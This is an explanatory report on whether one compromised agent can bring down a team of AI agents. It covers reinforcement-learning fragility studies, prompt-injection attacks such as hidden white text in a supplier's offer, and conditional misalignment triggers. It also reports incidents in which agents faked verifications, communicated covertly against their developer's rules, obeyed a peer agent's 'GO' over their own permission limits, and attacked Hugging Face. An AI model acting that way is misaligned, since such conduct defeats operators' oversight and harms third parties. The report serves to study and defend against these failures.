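# Whether one bad agent can bring down a system of many AI agents

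## What a team of AI agents is, and what teammate fragility means

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. Most of the agents that companies now use have a large language model at their centre, with software around it that gives the model tools and a memory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how such an agent works in a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task. The surrounding software carries out the action the model has chosen, such as a search, an email or a payment. The model then receives the outcome and plans again. The report does not count a program without this loop as an agent, so it excludes workflows, which are fixed sequences of calls to a language model. An earlier report from the same institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for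 Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), notes that workflows can pass errors from one step to the next in much the same way as agents, so the distinction matters less for safety than one might expect.

Researchers often write that agents "plan", "negotiate" or "collude". In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use such words to describe patterns of output, without implying that the programs have human understanding or intent.

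A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, lists the channels for this as messages, shared memory or files, joint decisions, and delegated tasks. The agents in a system, called its members, count separately even if they all run on the same language model, because the definition depends on whether they interact, not on how many models they use. A single agent that drafts, criticises and corrects its own work in several passes is still one agent. If a company runs seven agents that never exchange messages or use the same files, those agents don't form a multi-agent system.

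### A purchasing department of seven agents

For example, a purchasing department might consist of seven agents. A coordinator receives requests from the company's human managers, such as four hundred office chairs by March, and writes the specification. A reader extracts prices, delivery dates and terms from the suppliers' offers. A checker looks up each supplier and confirms that it exists, is solvent and owns the bank account on its invoice. Three assessors debate which offer to take, then vote. A payer places the order and sends the money.

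There are several ways to connect these seven. The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the system's topology.

In a chain, each member works from what the previous one passed along. The coordinator sends the specification to the reader, the reader sends a summary to the checker, and so on down to the payer. If the reader misplaces a decimal point, the wrong price reaches the payer unless a later member checks it against the original offer.

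In a flat group, all seven write to one common channel and none is in charge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a real case, a demonstration that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents running on its model Claude worked in parallel on a problem in AI safety research and shared their findings through a common forum. By the company's account, they recovered 97 percent of the task's performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a week. Results like these explain why anyone would want a team of agents.

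In the third arrangement, an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Here the coordinator takes that role, and the other six members report to it without talking to each other. This makes the orchestrator a hub, a member with far more connections or authority than the rest.

An open network reaches beyond the company. The department's agents negotiate with the suppliers' sales agents and book transport through a haulier's agent. Reid and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that this changes who can step in when something goes wrong. The company fully controls a connection between two of its own agents. A contract or a platform's rules may govern a connection to another company's agent, and a connection to an unknown agent on the open web may have no rules at all.

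Real systems mix these forms, and a diagram of the connections doesn't show which members hold credentials, budgets and the right to delegate. Yang and colleagues treat this placement of authority separately from topology. The payer in the purchasing department might receive messages from only one colleague and still be the only member that can empty the account.

### Teammate fragility and the argument built on it

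The worry about one bad agent comes from a different branch of AI, reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In cooperative reinforcement learning, several policies, one for each member of a team, train together on one shared reward, such as a point for every game the team wins. Over many games, each policy adapts to the others' behavior. Unless the designers include bad teammates in the training, no policy has to learn to cope with a teammate that works against it.

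Teammate fragility is a cooperative team's tendency to lose most of its performance when one member deviates. It is a property of the whole team, so a team of mediocre players can be more robust than a team of excellent ones.

Let J(π₁, …, πₙ) be the share of games that n policies win together. The team is fragile at member i if replacing πᵢ with some other policy π′, while the other n − 1 policies stay the same, brings J below half of its original value. Because π′ can be the worst policy an attacker could find, an ordinary malfunction may lower J far less. In experiments with the video game StarCraft II, one compromised member, which no longer did its job as intended, made a winning team certain to lose.

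From there it is a short way to an alarming conclusion:

1. Cooperative teams of agents collapse when one member deviates.
2. Companies, markets and public bodies will run on teams of agents.
3. So one bad agent can collapse an institution.

The third line does not follow from the first two. It needs several further premises, and each of them is a question of fact.

Findings about fragility in teams that trained together may not transfer to teams of language-model agents, which have a different history. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 groups of engineers who had agents in live or pilot use. Fourteen of the 20 used language models as supplied, with no further training, and only one used models that had gone through reinforcement learning for the purpose. In a typical purchasing department, the reader and payer agents would never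 have practised together on a shared reward, so they may lack whatever brittleness comes from close mutual adaptation. They may have other weaknesses, since language-model agents take in one another's arguments and instructions as text. Reid and colleagues (2026) based their report on language-model agents and wrote that their framework "may generalise" to narrow reinforcement-learning systems, without claiming that it does. Applying findings from reinforcement-learning teams to language-model agents calls for the same caution.

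The argument also assumes that the bad member is in a position to do serious damage. An assessor that goes wrong has only one vote in three, so it does damage only if it persuades a colleague. If the payer goes wrong, money leaves the account whatever the assessors decided. The orchestrator's role is even more sensitive. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues observe that when an orchestrator splits a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the failure affects every member below it, and those members generally cannot see enough of the whole task to notice. Knowing only that one agent is bad is therefore not enough to conclude that the team will collapse.

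Next, the other agents must fail to catch the problem. There is some reason to think they often will. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues say that a language-model agent typically accepts a colleague's faulty output as a valid premise, where a person might question a dubious figure. But they also say that several agents can correct individual errors by voting or averaging their answers. How often a given team catches a given error has to be measured, and it depends on whether anyone assigned the checker to look for it.

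Most existing systems also have people on the team. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 68 percent of the deployed systems in their survey ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 92.5 percent served human users rather than other software. The data come from April to November 2025 and lean towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight a year later. The survey still shows that teams of agents with no one watching were far from the norm.

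The last premise, implied by the word "one", is easy to overlook: the other members are sound. Suppose instead that the three assessors run on the same model, and that an oddly worded offer misleads it. The offer then misleads all three, and their vote is unanimous. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents come from a single specification, the same flaw can appear in all of them, which has no analogue in a workforce of people who think independently. Yang and colleagues add that agreement among members that share a model or sources can make the evidence for a decision look stronger than it is. Such a failure may well be worse than one bad agent, and it calls for a different remedy, since replacing the assessor that first showed the fault leaves the flaw in the other two.

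Even if all these premises hold for the purchasing department, the company still has a bank with payment limits, an auditor, and managers who notice when the chairs do not arrive. Evidence that one bad agent can bring down a team is therefore not enough to show that it can bring down an institution.

### Stopping, erring and doing harm

"Collapse" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from people using evidence about one to support claims about another.

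The system may stop working. For example, the payer crashes, or the assessors keep arguing and never vote, so no chairs arrive. The system may also keep working but give wrong answers, so the department buys chairs from the more expensive supplier. Or it may do harm, as when the payer sends the money to a fraudster's account.

Losing a game of StarCraft is only a loss of performance, so experiments with game-playing teams give no direct information about harm. Studies of language-model teams often report a fall in accuracy, which belongs under wrong answers. Yang and colleagues count a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a property that someone has stated in advance and set out to protect. For example, "Money goes only to suppliers whose account the checker has confirmed" would be such a property, but "the department finds the lowest price"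 probably would not.

The three don't always occur together. A department can pick the right supplier every time and still do harm because the reader leaks each bidder's prices to a competitor. A wrong answer does no harm if a manager spots it before the order goes out. Designers can also accept more of one outcome to get less of another. A payer that halts whenever two documents disagree will bring the department to a standstill more often but pay fewer fraudsters. That may suit an office that can wait a week for chairs, but not a hospital that needs blood bags sooner. For this reason, Reid and colleagues distinguish failures from their consequences in their 2026 report, and hold that the same failure can justify very different precautions in two deployments.

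### How common such systems are in late 2026

The second line of the argument is partly a forecast, and current evidence gives it only limited support. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. These figures cover agents of every kind, including assistants that work alone.

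Agents that work together are much scarcer. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports on a survey of 501 senior people at US organisations between April and June. Fifteen percent had what Deloitte calls scaled, orchestrated multi-agent adoption, and many of those used it for low-risk work with low returns. Another 43 percent were extending agents across functions, and 42 percent were still testing them or had a few in use. Every organisation in the sample was at least piloting agents, so the share among all US organisations is presumably well below 15 percent. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) describes scaled multi-agent systems as "rarer still" than agents in serious production use.

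Consultancies earn money from clients who feel they have fallen behind, but Reid and colleagues, who have no such interest, reached the same conclusion in their 2026 report. After consulting online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, they concluded that multi-agent coordination by design "is rare". Software development was the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start several worker agents under an orchestrator. In customer service, one agent may pass a query to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. This fits the interviews by Pan and colleagues a year earlier, in which 16 of 20 systems followed a task sequence that engineers had set in advance.

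Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI* cites data from the software company Databricks showing that multi-agent use among its customers rose by 327 percent over four months of 2025. That is more than a fourfold increase, but the starting level is unstated, and Databricks sells agents itself.

The largest numbers come from the AI companies themselves. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is more than 21,000 blocked actions. All of these figures rely on Anthropic's own data. The agents don't necessarily form a single system, because that depends on which of them can affect one another, which can't be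 determined from the count.

The surveys have the same uncertainty because they ask about systems that somebody deliberately built. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues mention that assistants working for different employees can meet through a shared document, calendar or codebase. By the definition above, those assistants already form a multi-agent system, although nobody designed it and no executive would think to report it. Agents can also find connections that their operators meant to prevent, as happened before the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Multi-agent systems are therefore probably more common than the 15 percent figure suggests, but nobody has measured by how much.

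Executives expect the planned kind to catch up. In the Deloitte survey, 25 percent thought that most of their agents would coordinate with one another across functions within two years, and 58 percent within four. For now, a purchasing department of seven agents with authority to pay would be unusual in an ordinary company, and the people most exposed to a bad agent are those who build software and AI models.

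## Three ways a member can go wrong

Suppose the purchasing department orders its four hundred chairs from a supplier it should have rejected. The order looks the same in the company's records whatever the cause. The reader may have misread a price. The supplier may have planted instructions in its offer that an agent followed. Or the model behind the checker may have learned in training to report suppliers as solvent without looking them up.

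Each explanation is a different threat model, a set of assumptions about what goes wrong and what any wrongdoer can do. An accidental fault is an unintentional error. In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of a member, for instance through text the member reads. In intrinsic misalignment, a member pursues a goal its operators did not intend, with no outside attacker.

A request for information that the US government published in the Federal Register (2026) similarly distinguishes between attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that may still do damage, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. A backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger, is a mixed case because an outsider creates it, as with a hijacking, but it is part of the model itself and survives a restart.

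| | Accidental fault | Hijacking | Intrinsic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gaps in ability, chance variation, ambiguous messages | An attacker's text, tools or access | Training that taught or rewarded the wrong thing |
| How often | Depends on model and task; a company can measure it beforehand | Depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed | Unknown outside simulations |
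| Adapts to defences? | No | Yes, because the attacker does | Possibly, through further training |
| Hides? | Not on purpose, but errors can look convincing | Often | Sometimes, in simulations |
| One member or many? | One if it is chance, every copy if it is a blind spot | Potentially every member that reads the text | Potentially every copy in the same circumstances |
| Does replacing the member cure it? | Yes for chance errors, no for blind spots | Yes, if memory and inputs are clean | Only if the replacement runs on a model without the flaw |

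### Accidental faults

Reid and colleagues (2025) trace accidental faults to several features of language models. Their abilities are unexpectedly uneven, so a model that solves expert coding problems may fail at a basic web page. A small change in the wording of a request can change the answer. Over a long task, an agent may lose track of its earlier instructions. Models also choose their output partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time.

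In the purchasing department, the reader might misread a price of €105.00 per chair as €10.50. The assessors then compare the other offers with the wrong price and vote unanimously for the wrong supplier. The department places an order for €4,200 and receives an invoice for €42,000.

Whether a second attempt helps depends on the kind of error. If the reader made a random mistake, another reading will probably give the right price. If its model cannot handle the layout of that price list, every copy will misread it every time. Reid and colleagues are referring to this second kind of error when they call a model's abilities "spiky", meaning that its weak spots are consistent from one attempt to the next.

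Sometimes the fault is a misunderstanding between two members. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout. Replacing either agent with a fresh copy would not remove the ambiguity.

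The fault rate depends on both the model and the task, so there is no general figure. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on a hundred fairly hard maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about a quarter on its own and GPT-4o mini about four fifths. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in a different set of competition problems. A company can measure its own rate by running the reader on a thousand old offers whose prices it already knows. The result will hold as long as new offers resemble the old ones, because accidental faults don't adapt to get around a check.

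### Hijacking

Attackers usually hijack an agent through indirect prompt injection. They place instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The chair supplier might add white text on a white page, telling any AI system to rank this offer first and not mention the hidden text. If the assessors open the original document as well as the reader, the attack has a chance to hijack each of them instead of only the reader.

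*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, participants had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

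Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real supplier would know much less. But even a low success rate is a concern when an attacker can easily try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 percent chance each time would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

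*INFUSE* (2026), a test set from October, gives higher figures. The agent was compromised in 19.6 percent of attack runs according to a model acting as judge, and in 15.4 percent according to a rule-based check. Its tasks and scoring are different, and the models tested include small, old ones such as GPT-4o mini, so the higher figures don't show that attacks have become more effective. Neither study measures how often anyone attacks a working system. An agent that buys office chairs may almost never be attacked, while one that reads the open web all day is much more exposed.

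The main difference between hijacking and accidental faults is that an attacker can learn. Participants in the competition watched how agents responded and revised their attacks, and successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. A defence that stops current attacks may therefore do little once attackers revise their methods.

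Restarting a hijacked agent clears the attacker's text from its working memory, but this solves the problem only if the text isn't also stored somewhere else. The offer may still be in the inbox, or the reader may have written "preferred supplier" into a file that its replacement will consult. Yang and colleagues' review found that shared memory, newly created agents and delegated authority can all let a compromise persist after its source is gone. They add that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

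Yang and colleagues also distinguish four positions from which an attacker can start:

- An outsider controls content or services beyond the system, like the supplier with its white print.
- A user works through an authorised interface. An employee could hide an instruction in an ordinary request for chairs.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, perhaps through stolen credentials for the checker.
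- An infrastructure attacker controls a component that the agents share, such as the coordinator, the message router, the shared memory or the monitoring software.

The damage an attacker can do depends on more than their position. An outsider whose text reaches the payer may be more dangerous than someone who fully controls one assessor. An attacker who can rewrite messages in transit may not need a bad member, in which case replacing all seven agents would not solve the problem.

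### Intrinsic misalignment

Training can also teach a model the wrong habits. Suppose the checker's model earned reward in training for every completed verification, and nobody tested whether the verifications were real. The checker might then mark a nearly bankrupt supplier as solvent without looking it up. The supplier wins the vote on price, takes the deposit and never delivers. The checker could have done the lookup, and nobody attacked it.

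*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable behaviour in leading models, including agents that covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts. These cases come from simulations, so they show that current models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use. The companies' own assessments don't give a rate either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Such a rating is a judgement that can't be converted into failures per thousand tasks.

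A misaligned model can also adapt, though more slowly than a human attacker. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns against relying on a second language model to catch and penalise bad behaviour during training. If the behaviour still earns high reward, training will favour subtler versions that the second model misses. And if the company replaces the checker with a fresh copy of the same model, the copy will behave the same way.

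### Models that misbehave only in some settings

A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves well in most settings and badly in one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treated this separately from coherent misaligned goals, and described what the company had found as "limited".

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Mixing in good examples seemed to prevent this, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it only hid the problem.

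Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7 percent were when they made a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

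In a second experiment, insecure code made up the bad fifth of the training data. When told to format answers as Python code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when most of the training data was insecure code. In a third experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. Those models also passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues.

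Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial, and the models are now old. They are concerned because ordinary training data also contains a few bad examples among many good ones. In the purchasing department, the checker might skip its lookups only when a request is marked urgent, so the company could test it on a thousand routine requests and find nothing wrong.

Anderson argues that this kind of misalignment could make many instances misbehave at once, because if something in the context makes one instance misbehave, others in that context are likely to follow. He thinks a large group could suddenly start misbehaving even if its members didn't secretly pursue the same goal in every setting, as much of the older worry about AI supposes. He describes two ways this could happen. Agents may pick up bad behaviour from one another, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face,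 where an agent's reasoning cited its peers' actions as grounds to continue. Or many agents may share an environment, such as a company's codebase, that contains a trigger for all of them.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* notes that only one AI company's risk report had explicitly discussed such spread.

Anderson himself raises the main doubt, which is that nobody knows how strong the spread between agents is. The agents in the Hugging Face attack probably found their shared message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers may have given them a justification for something they would have done anyway. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this kind of spread is currently easy to mitigate.

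These doubts apply mostly to the first route. A trigger in a shared environment works even if agents don't influence each other, and the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues make such triggers plausible. But they tested models one at a time, and most answers were acceptable even with the cue. At a rate of 8.7 percent, a trigger that reached seven hundred copies once each would make about sixty of them misbehave on average.

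### Why one safeguard does not cover all three

A majority vote works well against independent faults. If each of three assessors gets a yes-or-no question wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). An instruction hidden in the offer makes their errors dependent, because all three assessors read it. In the worst case, the vote then adds no protection, just as when the assessors share a flawed model.

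A safeguard against one kind of failure can weaken protection against another. To catch a misplaced decimal point, the company might have a second agent reread the original offer, but that exposes the second agent to any instructions hidden in it. Passing along only a short summary protects later members from the hidden text, but leaves them unable to spot the reader's mistake. A filter that scans offers for hidden instructions won't catch a misread price or a checker that skips its work.

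A designer who doesn't know which cause to expect can plan for the worst. The Byzantine model takes its name from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree although some may be traitors. It makes no assumption about why a member fails or how it will then behave. A Byzantine member can stay silent, lie, or tell one member that a supplier is solvent and another that it is bankrupt. A system that works whatever such a member does will also work when that member has misread a price or been tricked by a hidden instruction.

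*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, uses the term "Byzantine agent" more narrowly, to mean one that produces inconsistent or nonsensical output, which it notes is easier to detect than persuasion. Colluding agents form a separate category. Passing the Byzantine test therefore does not show that a system can withstand a Byzantine member in the classical sense.

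The model is general enough to treat every error as the work of a traitor, but this ignores what the company knows about how often errors occur. The company may then pay for many extra agents when one comparison with the original offer would be enough. The model also obscures the possibility that some agents can be corrected. For this reason, Lee and colleagues divide Byzantine agents into two groups. Faulty agents follow the rules of the exchange but give wrong or noisy answers, while adversarial agents ignore the rules and may send different messages to different neighbours. The other agents cannot tell the two apart, but Lee and colleagues call the faulty ones "temporary" because discussion may correct them.

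Their experiments give this some support. Four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversarial one exchanged answers to maths problems. Each agent scored its neighbours' answers, could discard the worst, and then revised its own. On a set of 500 problems, with all seven agents connected to one another, the weak agents improved from 42 to 55 percent correct, and the strong ones from 68 to 72 percent. Expelling every agent that gave a wrong answer would have removed members that could recover. However, Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident faulty agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong. Their adversary was also mild by Byzantine standards, as it only repeated a weak model's answers while claiming complete confidence.

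The Byzantine model is also less pessimistic than it sounds. It allows a bad member to do anything, but its guarantees hold only while the number of bad members stays under a limit, classically a third of the group. The seven agents in the purchasing department could therefore tolerate two bad members. If all seven run on one model, a single hidden instruction or unlucky trigger could make three of them go bad within an afternoon, and the guarantees would no longer hold.

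## What reinforcement-learning teams tell us about language-model teams

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) shows that one compromised member can take a winning team to certain defeat. The team controlled five units in StarCraft II, two Stalkers that shoot from a distance and three Zealots that fight up close, against an enemy with the same five units.

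Lin and colleagues trained the team with a method called QMIX. Each agent has a network that takes in what the agent can currently see and assigns a value to each action it could take. During training, a second network combines the values of the five agents' chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward, and the training procedure adjusts all the networks together to make that estimate accurate. After training, the second network is no longer used. Each agent picks the action with the highest value, based on its own partial view of the battle, and sends no messages to the others.

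The attack on one of the Stalkers had two steps. First, the researchers trained a new policy to find which of that Stalker's actions would hurt the team most. They kept the other four policies fixed, so the attacker could treat the four teammates as part of the environment. This made the problem ordinary reinforcement learning with the goal reversed. The attacker searched for the policy π′ that minimises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗRₜ, where Rₜ is the team's reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

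In the second step, the researchers made small changes to what the Stalker observed, so that its original policy would choose the harmful action. Each observation was 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9 percent to zero. Misleading the Stalker reduced the team's reward almost exactly as much as controlling it directly. This result is relevant to hijacking because a supplier who hides instructions in an offer also influences an agent through its input.

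### Why an optimised policy does more damage

Lin and colleagues also took direct control of the Stalker and compared several ways of choosing bad actions, with 500 games for each.

| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network valued least | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy optimised to hurt the team | 9.39 | 0% |

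An agent that always takes the action with the lowest value may do less damage than one with an optimised policy, because it considers only one move at a time. A Stalker that did this walked out of the enemy's sight, stayed there and was still alive when the game ended. The optimised policy learned from the results of whole games, so it could find sequences of moves whose harm only appears later and exploit the way teammates react. Under this policy, the Stalker hid until its team was almost beaten, then approached the enemy and got itself killed. At times it lured some of its teammates as well.

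However, the optimised policy was only slightly more damaging than random actions, which require no attacker and left the team with only 17 wins in 500 games. In a battle of five units against five, effectively losing one fighter was nearly enough to decide the outcome. Lin and colleagues did not report results for a team of four, which would have shown how much of the damage came from missing firepower and how much from teammates who had never trained with such a partner.

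The win rate fell to zero, but the reward fell by only about half, because a team earns reward for harming the enemy even if it then loses. In a task that gives credit for partial success, the same failure would look much less severe.

### Larger teams, weaker attackers and real robots

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a larger team and a second training method, MAPPO. They trained one agent as a "traitor" while its teammates kept their policies. In the five-agent team, the traitor cut the win rate to zero with either training method. In a team of eleven, the rate fell from 100 percent to zero with MAPPO and to 6.25 percent with QMIX. Each figure comes from only 32 games, so 6.25 percent means two wins. Even with so few games, the six extra members clearly did not protect the team.

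In a separate test, Guo and colleagues left every agent in place and slightly distorted what the agents observed. The five-agent QMIX team won 9 percent of its games, and the MAPPO team won 66 percent. The agents' own networks had the same structure in both teams, so Guo and colleagues suspect the training process caused the gap.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, tested an attacker with fewer advantages. It could not alter what its teammates saw, inspect their networks or choose which member to control. It could only act as one member of the team, after practising with that team in training. The researchers gave it an extra reward for influencing its teammates. They counted only influence that ran from the attacker to the teammates, because the attacker could otherwise have earned the reward by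 adapting to them. They also trained a second program to work out which action by each teammate would hurt the team most.

This method did more damage than earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the teammates reached the enemy at different times, so the first to arrive died before the rest could help. The others spread their fire over several targets instead of focusing on one. Nobody had tampered with these teammates, yet they failed to coordinate, so missing firepower cannot fully explain why such teams collapse.

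Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small physical robots that had to gather in one place. It worked better than the alternatives, but the group was far from collapsing. In the example they photographed, the attacker drew one robot away to join it, while the others gathered as usual.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used 22 tasks to study a still weaker attacker, which adds small distortions to the agents' observations without knowing their policies, actions or rewards. The distortions are meant to make the agents disagree about their situation, such as which enemy is weakest. One version of the attack first learns how the agents' observations normally correspond, and 1,000 steps of recorded observations can be enough for this. This version stayed strong when it attacked only part of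 a team, as long as it reached at least half of the agents.

This result is consistent with the earlier findings. Slightly distorting what a member sees is a much weaker intervention than replacing its behaviour, so the attacker has to reach more members. But the result limits the claim that one member is enough. That claim holds when an attacker controls the member's behaviour or knows its network well enough to steer it.

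### Which conditions language-model teams share

At least five conditions helped make these reinforcement-learning teams fragile. The members had trained together on one reward, relied on fixed conventions, needed nearly every member to complete the task, and had no way to question a teammate. The attacker could also practise freely against them.

Joint training is the condition ordinary language-model teams most clearly lack, since most of the engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed used their models without further training. This may be changing, because some AI companies now train their models to work with other agents.

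The two kinds of team also differ in how their conventions work. StarCraft agents often win by all shooting at the weakest enemy, and no agent announces the target. The habit exists only in their networks and works only while they see the situation in the same way. The attacks by Li and colleagues and by Andam and colleagues both exploited this dependence on a shared view. Language-model agents can put their conventions into words, such as a rule that the payer sends money only after the checker has confirmed the account. A written rule probably makes a deviation easier to spot, but an impostor can also learn from it exactly what to write.

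Language-model agents can also develop conventions that nobody wrote down in advance. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how these agents came to coordinate using words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. Any agent that could write to the message board could use the same words.

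Language-model teams differ in how much they need every member. Andam and colleagues found that performance dropped fastest in versions of a food-gathering game where all the agents had to act on an item at the same time. The purchasing department has a similar weakness if it works as a chain, but it can do without one of its three assessors. It can also usually wait a day while someone replaces a faulty checker, whereas a StarCraft team has to finish the battle with the members it has.

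The clearest advantage of language models is that they can question a teammate. The other StarCraft agents could not ask the Stalker why it was walking away, and their policies did not change during the game. A language-model assessor that is told a supplier is solvent can ask for evidence, look the supplier up or disregard the message. In the maths experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents that could discard their neighbours' worst answers improved despite an adversarial member. Lin and colleagues suggested that agents in game-playing teams could do something similar by estimating the value of their teammates' actions to identify a malicious teammate. The StarCraft agents therefore had no way to check their teammates partly because of how they were designed.

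An agent that can refuse does not always do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. Another agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. A different agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent, which no human had put in charge.

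These agents ran on a few models from one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence about teams that combine separately trained models. The experiments on debate and group agreement in later sections test more directly how often a bad message succeeds.

The last condition was that the attacker had plenty of practice. In the studies by Lin, Guo and Li and their colleagues, the attacker trained against the same fixed team it would later attack. Lin and colleagues also needed access to the inner workings of the Stalker's network to calculate how to change its observations. A dishonest chair supplier would normally have neither advantage. It might guess which commercial model the department uses and practise on a copy, but it would not know the department's instructions or how its agents pass on information.

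A lack of practice makes a bad language-model agent less likely to manipulate its teammates in finely tuned ways, but the agent can still harm the team. In the 2020 experiment, random actions were enough to lose almost every game, and Andam and colleagues did damage with very little information. A lack of practice also doesn't protect a department when the only agent that can make payments stops working properly.

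### Training models to work as subagents

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident shows why the comparison must account for joint training. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to launch a small number of subagents, which are agents that take on part of another agent's task. The agents exchange information through a collaboration tool. Like a StarCraft team, they learn in a setting that rewards cooperation with whichever agent they are working with.

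According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. In its blog post, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, attributing the unauthorised communication to habits that spread from multi-agent training. It describes separately how agents adopted one another's goals. The link between subagent training and deference therefore depends on Anderson's second-hand account.

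OpenAI says the communication habit developed from rare cases during training in which agents without the collaboration tool found other ways to make contact. Typically, one agent left a note in shared storage, often just as a memory aid, and another found it and realised that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour, according to OpenAI. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This shows that a habit learned in authorised teamwork can carry over to a setting where the developer has forbidden it. Deference could plausibly spread in the same way.

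If it does, co-adaptation would return in a different form. QMIX agents adapt to particular partners, so their habits may be useless in another team, but a model that has learned to act on other agents' messages would do so in every team it joined. The purchasing department might then combine agents that had never worked together and still have a checker that too readily accepts instructions from the reader. This habit would be hard to train away as long as every orchestrator in training gave sound instructions, because a subagent that questioned them would only lose time.

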